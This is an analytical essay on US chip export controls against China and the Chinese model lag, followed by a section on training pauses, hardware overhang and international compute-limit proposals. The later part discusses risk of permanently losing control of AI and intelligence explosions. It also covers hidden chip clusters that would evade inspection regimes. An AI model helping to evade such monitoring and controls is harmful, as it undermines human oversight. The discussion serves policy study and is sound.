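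Huawei appears to expect the shortage to continue. According to Stan, it has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Export controls on memory therefore still limit Huawei's production two years after they began, but part of its 2027 plan relies on buyers getting around them.

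The shortage has also raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, after an increase of 20% to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the chip would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000 and the B300 still costs $40,000, the B300 provides almost twice the bandwidth and about six times the 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

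Investors are more optimistic about volume. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) quotes an investment director on the market's expectations for the Ascend 950 and 960. Huawei can now make tens of thousands of these chips a month, and investors think output might grow to over 100,000 or several times that. At 300,000 a month, Huawei would make 3.6 million a year, 15 times as many as Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support in 2026. Until CXMT's production grows by a similar factor, most of those chips would need smuggled or ordinary memory.

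## The November 2026 limits on rented chips and the lag of Chinese models

Chinese developers who cannot buy enough chips at home have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States restricted these rentals. The rule reduces the compute available to Chinese companies, but its effect on model capability is harder to predict, because Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones even though their developers have much less compute.

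### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not import. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, however, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales of advanced chips meant for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

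In summer 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that this led a US agency to start mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. In early November Nvidia set its own limit, which Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes as a quota that reserves 51% for non-Chinese customers at Nvidia's cloud partners.

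The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located, and it counts a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries as Chinese. It also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

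Whoever supplies the chips is primarily responsible for applying for a licence. But an operator that bought its chips to serve non-Chinese customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones. Operators that already had Chinese customers risk losing future chip supplies if they don't get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is

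12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks with B300s. With 760 H100s, a developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years.

A Chinese developer might try to rent just under 760 chips at each of many sites and train across them with a method like DiLoCo. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need about a hundred such sites, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the quality lost when sites synchronise rarely. The rule addresses this by adding up the chips of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network. It is unclear whether that would cover unrelated operators whose only connection is a common customer. Small sites would be more useful for running models, or for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, since neither requires much communication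 between sites.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The same hardware can often train language models, so BIS will have to find out what a customer runs. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. No licence is needed under this requirement if the recipient has a US parent and the exporter reports the sale.

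One gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access as an export, but the Senate had not yet approved it when 华尔街见闻 reported on it in August.

### Compute rented before the rule

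The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected in October 2026 how much compute Chinese companies would have if earlier trends continued. 정 gives the figures for the total and the rented part, and subtracting one from the other gives the rest:

| Millions of H100e | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All other chips | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **4.6** | **8.8** |

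Rented chips make up less than a quarter of Chinese companies' stock but 43% of its expected growth in 2027. If the companies lost all their rented chips, they would end 2027 with 6.0 million H100e, which they would otherwise have reached by about the end of May that year. On these figures, a complete and well-enforced ban would delay the growth of China's total compute by about seven months.

IFP's estimate of 1.0 million may be too low. ChinaTalk had already counted about that much remote compute in the spring. The single cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle was due to reach 250,000 B300e, or about 950,000 H100e, in summer 2026. Unless that cluster was late or much smaller than planned, IFP missed a large part of the market. Some of ByteDance's use may fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

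It can also be hard to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and rented servers to Alibaba and others, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited the chips in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If some were smuggled into China, a forecaster who counts all of Megaspeed's purchases as rented compute would misclassify those chips, and would count them twice if they also appeared in the forecaster's estimate of smuggled chips.

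The rule affected suppliers quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro could not deliver existing orders there, and that banks suspended loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. If all of that were chip rental at $2 per H100-hour, it would buy 6.3 billion chip-hours, equivalent to running about 240,000 H100s for three years. The true number could be quite different because the $12.58 billion may include buildings and power, and some of the delayed business may still go ahead.

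### Measures of the capability lag

In early 2026 Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

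| | Epoch AI, average | Epoch AI, October | Raschka, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models behind | Chinese | With downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Models ahead | American | Closed | Closed and publicly available |
| Tests | Index of many tests | Cybersecurity | Artificial Analysis scores |
| Period | Since 2023 | One date | One date |
| Lag | 7 months | 6–7 months | About 3 months |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the lag halved between October and December. A general index covers many skills that developers can improve with well-chosen training data. Cybersecurity tests tend to require long chains of correct steps, so a small difference in reliability has a large effect on the results. Only the first figure compares countries. The other two compare downloadable models with closed ones, so they could miss a stronger Chinese model that its developer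 had not released for download.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a better model, then grows until the next release. If Moonshot released a model every six months and each was three months behind at release, the lag would grow to nine months before the next release and average six. A measurement soon after a release can therefore give three months even if the long-run average is close to Epoch AI's. Releases by other Chinese developers make these swings smaller.

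None of these measures includes models that a company has trained but not released. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the measures understate how far Chinese developers lag.

### A constant lag and a growing difference in compute

A lag in months can stay the same while the difference in compute grows. Suppose American companies have 24 million H100e and Chinese companies 4 million, and both stocks grow 2.5-fold in a year. The difference grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e, but the ratio is still six to one. If training compute follows the same pattern and methods improve threefold a year on both sides, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. The lag is then

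ln 6 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.89 years, or about 11 months,

at the start and at the end of the year. Even the ratio could grow without a longer lag if methods improved faster, because followers would then need less time to make up each missing factor of compute.

A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. At the pace METR measured, with task length doubling every 131 days, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. When the frontier is at ten hours, the follower is at about three, and when the frontier reaches 100 hours, the follower is at about 32. The lag is seven months both times, but the difference has grown from seven hours to 68. (On tests with a maximum score, the difference eventually shrinks, as in the MIT models.)

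The observed lag of three to seven months is shorter than the 11 months in this example, so Chinese developers seem to do better than their total compute would suggest. This may be partly because total compute is the wrong comparison. The best available estimate for Kimi K3's training is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶, so the training runs may differ in size by a factor of four or less. In the same example, a factor of four corresponds to a lag of about eight months, or six if training compute grows fivefold a year, which leaves a much smaller advantage to explain.

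### Chips, methods and distillation

The causes of a short lag are hard to separate when several may have contributed to the same model, as with Moonshot's Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻 reports that on July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China's progress came from technological self-reliance and openness to cooperation.

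**Rented and imported chips** matter for training, which many Chinese companies do abroad. By IFP's figures, rented and smuggled chips make up 46% of Chinese companies' compute. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate Moonshot rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 7,800 H100s for three months. That is ten times the rule's threshold but less than 1% of the compute IFP thinks Chinese companies rent. The shortage is therefore likely to affect experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers the most.

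**Efficient training**, of which DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case, shortens the lag only if American developers lack the methods or gain less from them.

**Published research** saves followers from having to discover methods themselves. It helps every follower, including those with plenty of chips, so it cannot explain why one is ahead of another. Raschka put the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has no trouble getting chips and can read the same papers as Moonshot, so Moonshot must have had some other advantage, which could simply be better researchers or greater effort.

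**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for. It works well for skills that are visible in the answers, such as how to approach a programming problem. The developer still needs a capable base model and can copy a skill only after getting access to a model that has it.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, but distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers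 distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as standard practice.

Neither side gave a way to measure its claim, and each benefits if its claim is believed. If distillation is the main cause, the US government can say that its chip controls work and that theft explains the rest. Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering. The evidence fits the developers' account better. Modest training runs now produce models near the frontier, and DeepSeek's published methods save a lot of computing power without any copied answers. Distillation may still explain much of the difference between a lag of three months and one of seven.

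### Forecasts since the rule

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than Epoch AI's long-run average but three times Raschka's figure.

정 reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, because Chinese chips alone could not meet its needs. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was having trouble with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. If a model is three months behind on release and its successor takes a year, the lag reaches 15 months just before the successor arrives and averages nine months. Moonshot's warning is therefore worse news for China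 than the nine-month forecast, unless other developers release models in between. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the harm, since its suppliers may be applying for licences.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, forecasts the United States' lead over China in total compute. If the United States strictly enforced limits on rented and smuggled chips and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead would double from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grew slowly but 5-fold if it grew quickly. In another scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers, which keeps it under American supervision. The lead then peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030.

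Rhodium considers a mixture of the two most likely. But even the strict scenario implies a fairly small change in the lag. With effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, doubling the ratio adds

ln 2 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.34 years,

or about four months. This roughly agrees with the nine-month forecast if the present lag is around five or six months.

Smuggling could make up for some of the loss. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. At 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that is about 1.1 million H100e, or more if many of the chips are newer. The black market is expensive, though. Downing puts the price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. Enforcement is also growing. 정 reports that the United States plans to increase its export-control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 at the end of 2026, and to 65 a year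 later if Congress pays for them.

Chinese policy, such as the July instruction to use domestic chips for inference, assumes that these chips will be enough for widespread use of AI, even if they are not yet the best for training. This is plausible but leaves little margin. IFP estimates that without rented and smuggled chips, Chinese companies would have about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk calculated that a fivefold increase in inference during the year would need about 2.3 million H100e in service. That would leave very little for training and experiments, and much of the hardware is weaker at training. It helps that H100e figures understate how well Huawei's chips do at inference.

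SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to reverse their current practice by training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would comply with the rule, since an operator can serve users from small, separate sites that stay under the threshold. But developers would have to use the scarce Nvidia chips in China for training, leaving Chinese chips to handle domestic demand.

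### Results to look for in 2027

A longer lag in 2027 would not be enough to tell which measure caused it, because the limits on rented chips, the action against smugglers and the crackdown on distillation all came within a few months of each other. Comparing companies would help more. If rented chips were the main thing keeping the lag short, developers that relied on them should slow down more than those that own their hardware. Moonshot's forecast could be checked directly against its own release dates. The effect of the limits should appear mostly in the second half of the year, because developers may use rented chips until February 17 and can finish their spring models on them.

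If Chinese models instead depend on distillation, they should gain new skills shortly after an American company releases a model with those skills, and fall behind when the company restricts access or hides more of the model's reasoning. Chinese companies with plenty of chips would show the same pattern. A Chinese model that clearly led all American ones on an important skill would be strong evidence of independent progress, because there would have been no better model to copy.

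If the lag stays at three to seven months even though rented compute falls sharply and American companies block most distillation, efficient methods become the more likely explanation. Training reports with credible figures for tokens and chip-hours would help confirm this, especially if other laboratories could reproduce the results without using a stronger model's answers. If Amazon and other followers caught up with the frontier at the same pace as Chinese developers, that would suggest published research explains more of the progress.

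All these tests depend on how strictly the United States applies the rule. If BIS licenses many existing rentals, which it could, a short lag would be weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without them. So the first result to look for is the number of licences BIS grants by February 17.

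## Pauses and compute limits: whether unused chips would cause a later jump

Export controls limit the computing power of particular countries. Some people who worry that developers could lose control of advanced AI want limits that apply to everyone, including a halt to the training of stronger models. Opponents say a halt would create a hardware overhang. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their methods, so the first developer to resume training could build a model far stronger than any from before the halt.

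AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains why such a jump might be more dangerous than steady progress. Safety researchers would have less time to study the most capable models, and society would have to adapt to several years of change at once. Sam Altman argued in 2023 for building AGI early because of the same concern about spare compute.

### How much a two-year halt could store

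The yearly growth factors in the MIT models, 1.4 for operations per dollar and 2.8 for methods, give a rough size for the jump. After a two-year halt, a developer with an unchanged budget would have

(1.4 × 2.8)² ≈ 15 times

as much effective compute as before. If its spending also grew 3.57-fold a year, the figure would be

(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)² ≈ 196 times.

Without a halt, the same three rates would have raised effective compute by the same factor of 196. The halt delays the gain and then delivers some or all of it in one step. Together the rates multiply effective compute 14-fold a year, so one can convert each stored amount into months of ordinary progress:

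| What keeps growing for two years | Effective compute stored | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 2.0× | 3 months |
| Methods | 7.8× | 9 months |
| Both, with a constant budget | 15× | 12 months |
| Both, with spending up 3.57-fold a year | 196× | 24 months |

A developer with a constant budget would immediately make up one of the two lost years. Only the last row describes a full return to the old trend. The figures in the table are multiples of effective compute, and capability would rise less. By the loss formula in the MIT papers, a 15-fold increase in effective compute removes about a third of a model's avoidable error, and a 196-fold increase removes a little over half.

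The 196-fold increase in the last row would also be hard to achieve. About 25-fold of it comes from larger training runs. A run 25 times the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 4 million H100s for three months, more chips than OpenAI and Google DeepMind together were using at the end of 2025. Engineers who had not trained a large model for two years would probably work up to that size in stages.

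### Whether investment would continue

AI Impacts doubts that spending would keep growing through a halt. Young industries depend on investors who expect large future profits, and a ban would lead those investors to think the profits may never come. Investors can move their money quickly, while skilled workers leave more slowly but also take longer to return. Chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products, because AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPUs.

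A government might also never fully lift the ban. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists met at Asilomar the next year and replaced the halt with strict guidelines. The rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

The argument about chip demand is weaker now than when AI Impacts made it around the end of 2023. AI companies now use most of their compute to serve customers. A ban on training alone would let them continue doing so, and they would keep buying chips that they could later switch to training. They would presumably buy fewer, since part of today's spending is a bet on stronger models. If spending grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.57-fold, the effective compute available for training would still grow about 35-fold during a two-year halt, as much as it would in 16 months of ordinary progress.

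### Whether methods improve without large training runs

Better methods account for more of the stored gain than cheaper chips do, but researchers need compute to test them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

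A cap on operations and a cap on hardware speed would block different work. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed of 85 TFLOPS was about 1% of that of eight H100s. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data structures used to train a model among many chips, took almost no operations to develop but needed hardware with a speed of 50,000 TFLOPS. It would have been possible under a cap on operations but not under a cap of eight H100s.

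Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Barnett's count of innovations omits failed experiments, later tests on large models, methods that laboratories keep secret and all work on post-training. The operations used per innovation have also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on current trends the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with less compute would design smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

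A simple count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues traced most past gains to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer would still have been possible under either cap, but researchers found the better balance by comparing many training runs of different sizes, and a strict cap could have prevented those runs.

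Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is what limits research. In their model, once growth has settled into a steady pattern,

growth rate of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute.

Here λ measures how much research speeds up with extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

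Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would take seven years longer than on the existing trend. To test one part of the model, they compared training compute with time horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship was close to what they expected, but they do not consider two families decisive. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems could do so much research that compute stopped being the main constraint.

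The forecast used METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in autumn 2027, well before either forecast date. The growth of the largest known training runs, however, seems to have slowed. If capability is improving faster while training compute grows more slowly, a fixed ratio between the two is hard to defend, although laboratories may have increased their experimental compute without announcing it.

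The model still helps with the arithmetic of a halt. If experimental compute stayed constant, its equations would let methods improve more and more slowly. With β = 1, chosen only as an illustration, two years would bring a gain of

1 + 2 × ln 2.8 ≈ 3.1 times

instead of 7.8. Together with cheaper hardware, a constant budget would then store about 6 times the effective compute instead of 15. A law that also restricted research would reduce this further.

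### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress to see how often a technology catches up after an interruption. The graphs came from 21 of its own case studies and from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries on costs and production. To count as an example, a technology had to follow a clear trend, pause because of an outside cause, and then grow rapidly back towards the trend because an important input had kept improving.

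The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress stopped again.

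Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but for reasons internal to each technology. One generation of cable, for example, depended on three new techniques all working at once. AI Impacts considered the US prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which the government completely reversed. It found no usable figures on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

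AI Impacts concludes that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation for AI. The evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because the claim can only be tested on technologies that went through a long pause with an outside cause while their main input kept improving. Very few have. The land speed record is the one case that clearly qualifies, and it did grow quickly after the pause. Aircraft makers had paid for better engines while record attempts were stopped, and customers using existing AI models could similarly pay for better chips during a halt in training.

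Record-breaking cars also differ from AI in ways that make a jump in AI less likely. Few people had the money or the desire to build such cars, so a jet engine could sit unused for years, whereas AI companies look for ways to use new hardware immediately. The budget overhang that Andy Jones described in AI caused no visible jump, but no law had held developers back in that case.

### Two proposals for international limits

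A halt by one country would mostly give its rivals time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. The paper therefore proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It is meant to last, possibly for decades, until people know how to build safe AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

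In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also depends on an agreement between the two countries. Its authors recommend a slower path to superintelligence. One of them, Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the plan, describes how it would work. The proposals treat chips and research quite differently:

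| | MIRI agreement | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Governments locate them and keep any group of more than 16 H100e in monitored sites | The two countries trace about 98.5% and move them to data centres that both can inspect |
| New chips | Inspectors track them from the factory | Factories sell only to licensed buyers, and the stock keeps growing fast |
| Training | None above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Allowed up to a shared limit on capability, which rises over time |
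| Research on methods | Mostly banned | Published, with limits on which methods developers may use |
| End of the limits | When safety methods have a record of success over many years | A pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence from about 2040 |

The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what initially took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the compute of Grok 4. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that improves these methods. They think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

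The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep their chips to run existing models, so it leaves a hardware overhang in place. A government that broke the agreement could use 100,000 H100s to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. If countries had scrapped their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent violations.

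Plan A goes much further and deliberately builds up compute. It argues that capability gained from more hardware is easier to keep safe than capability gained from new methods. It also predicts that any agreement will eventually break down, as arms-control treaties have, and proposes using the time for safety research with the help of increasingly capable AI. Another reason for a time limit is that inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips. If China had 4.6 million H100e, as IFP forecasts for the end of 2026, 1.5% would be 69,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. Plan A estimates that such a hidden project would still take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI.

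Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this creates the very overhang that people fear. By the plan's figures, total compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Its authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take

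365 days ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days,

and in 2040, with 10,000 times the original compute, it would take 365 ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days. Published but forbidden methods would form a second overhang, because anyone who broke the agreement could start using all of them at once.

The plan relies on the threat of destruction to prevent this. American data centres would be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. Chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the rival government. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within days. It also doubts that they would want to, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return, and both countries' economies would by then depend on them.

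Forethought would prefer to stop hardware growth first and let capability rise slowly through better methods. Governments could later allow more chips if this went badly, whereas persuading companies to destroy chips they already have would be very difficult. The drawback is that methods leak to secret projects far more easily than chips do.

Plan A would also close most of the gap in total compute that export controls try to preserve. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the agreement. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed anything, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is today.

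Some readers of the AI Futures Project announcement wanted to dismantle the whole chip industry, including the factories and the machines that equip them. One commenter thought rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate a new agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much larger advantage if few other chips existed. The commenter answered that most chips fail after about five years, so a hidden project that could not buy replacements would not last.

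### Early and late pauses in the "Risk Ceilings" model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines when a pause does the most good. It models a laboratory's progress from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5% to 10%.

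Gan divides the risk into two parts. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and depends on how much capability rises. State hazard comes from operating the current model and builds up every month, including during a pause. Safety research reduces both, and each month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk.

A pause therefore lowers total risk only if

monthly rate of safety progress × remaining risk > current monthly state hazard.

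At the start, a pause that gives all compute to customers passes this test easily, with the left side at 0.060 and the right side at 0.002. By month 15 the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.051, so the same pause slightly raises the risk. If the laboratory instead spends the freed compute on safety research, that research progresses more than four times as fast, and a pause stays worthwhile until between months 16 and 17.

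Gan's formulas give these chances of losing control for 12-month pauses, compared with 75% for no pause. The calculation assumes that the laboratory resumes its original path at the original speed after the pause.

| Start of the pause | Freed compute serves customers | Freed compute goes to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 57% | 15% |
| Month 10 | 62% | 25% |
| Month 15 | 76% | 50% |
| Month 17 | 94% | 81% |

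Late pauses do badly because Gan assumes that a very capable model is dangerous to operate even if nobody trains a stronger one, and assigns half of the full-speed risk to this source. If all the risk came from training, waiting would add no risk and a pause would help whenever it began. A lower overall risk estimate would reduce the percentages but not move the turning points, because it shrinks both sides of the test equally.

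Gan also considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. At full speed the risk passes the scenario's ceiling in month 13.1, so the regulator cannot keep the promise if the pause begins later than that. One policy that stays below the ceiling starts with a year of safety research alone. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after that year the laboratory can follow its original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. The overhang makes development safer in this case because the laboratory can spend the rest on further safety research.

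The benefit depends on the laboratory limiting itself to that smaller share. If it went back to using half of its compute for development, then by the same formulas it would finish in about 11 months instead of 18, only five months behind the original schedule after a 12-month pause. Gan assumes that laboratories follow the rules and that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which AI Impacts gives good reasons to question.

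### Who controls the restart

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. One of his concerns is that compute and methods accumulated during the pause could cause explosive progress when it ends, which would be riskier than steady progress.

Under many of the assumptions he tests, Bostrom finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Gan prefers an early pause, but in Gan's scenario a strong model stays in use during the pause and remains dangerous. A developer that kept its finished system out of use and closely guarded would face less of that danger, and could study the system it needed to make safe. Bostrom's late pause is therefore reasonable if developers can contain the system, but otherwise reckless.

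In reply to the overhang objection, supporters of a pause argue that any body able to stop training worldwide could also control how it resumes. It could limit chip production and research during the pause, then allow training runs to grow in small steps afterwards. Following this reasoning, the MIRI proposal sets conditions rather than a date for lifting its limits.

The reply is convincing for a pause that ends by agreement, but it does not cover one that ends because a government withdraws or cheats, since the controlling body would then have lost its power. Stored chips are most dangerous in that situation, and the danger depends on how many there are. Limits on chip production would still slow a race after the agreement failed, but a schedule for resuming training would not.
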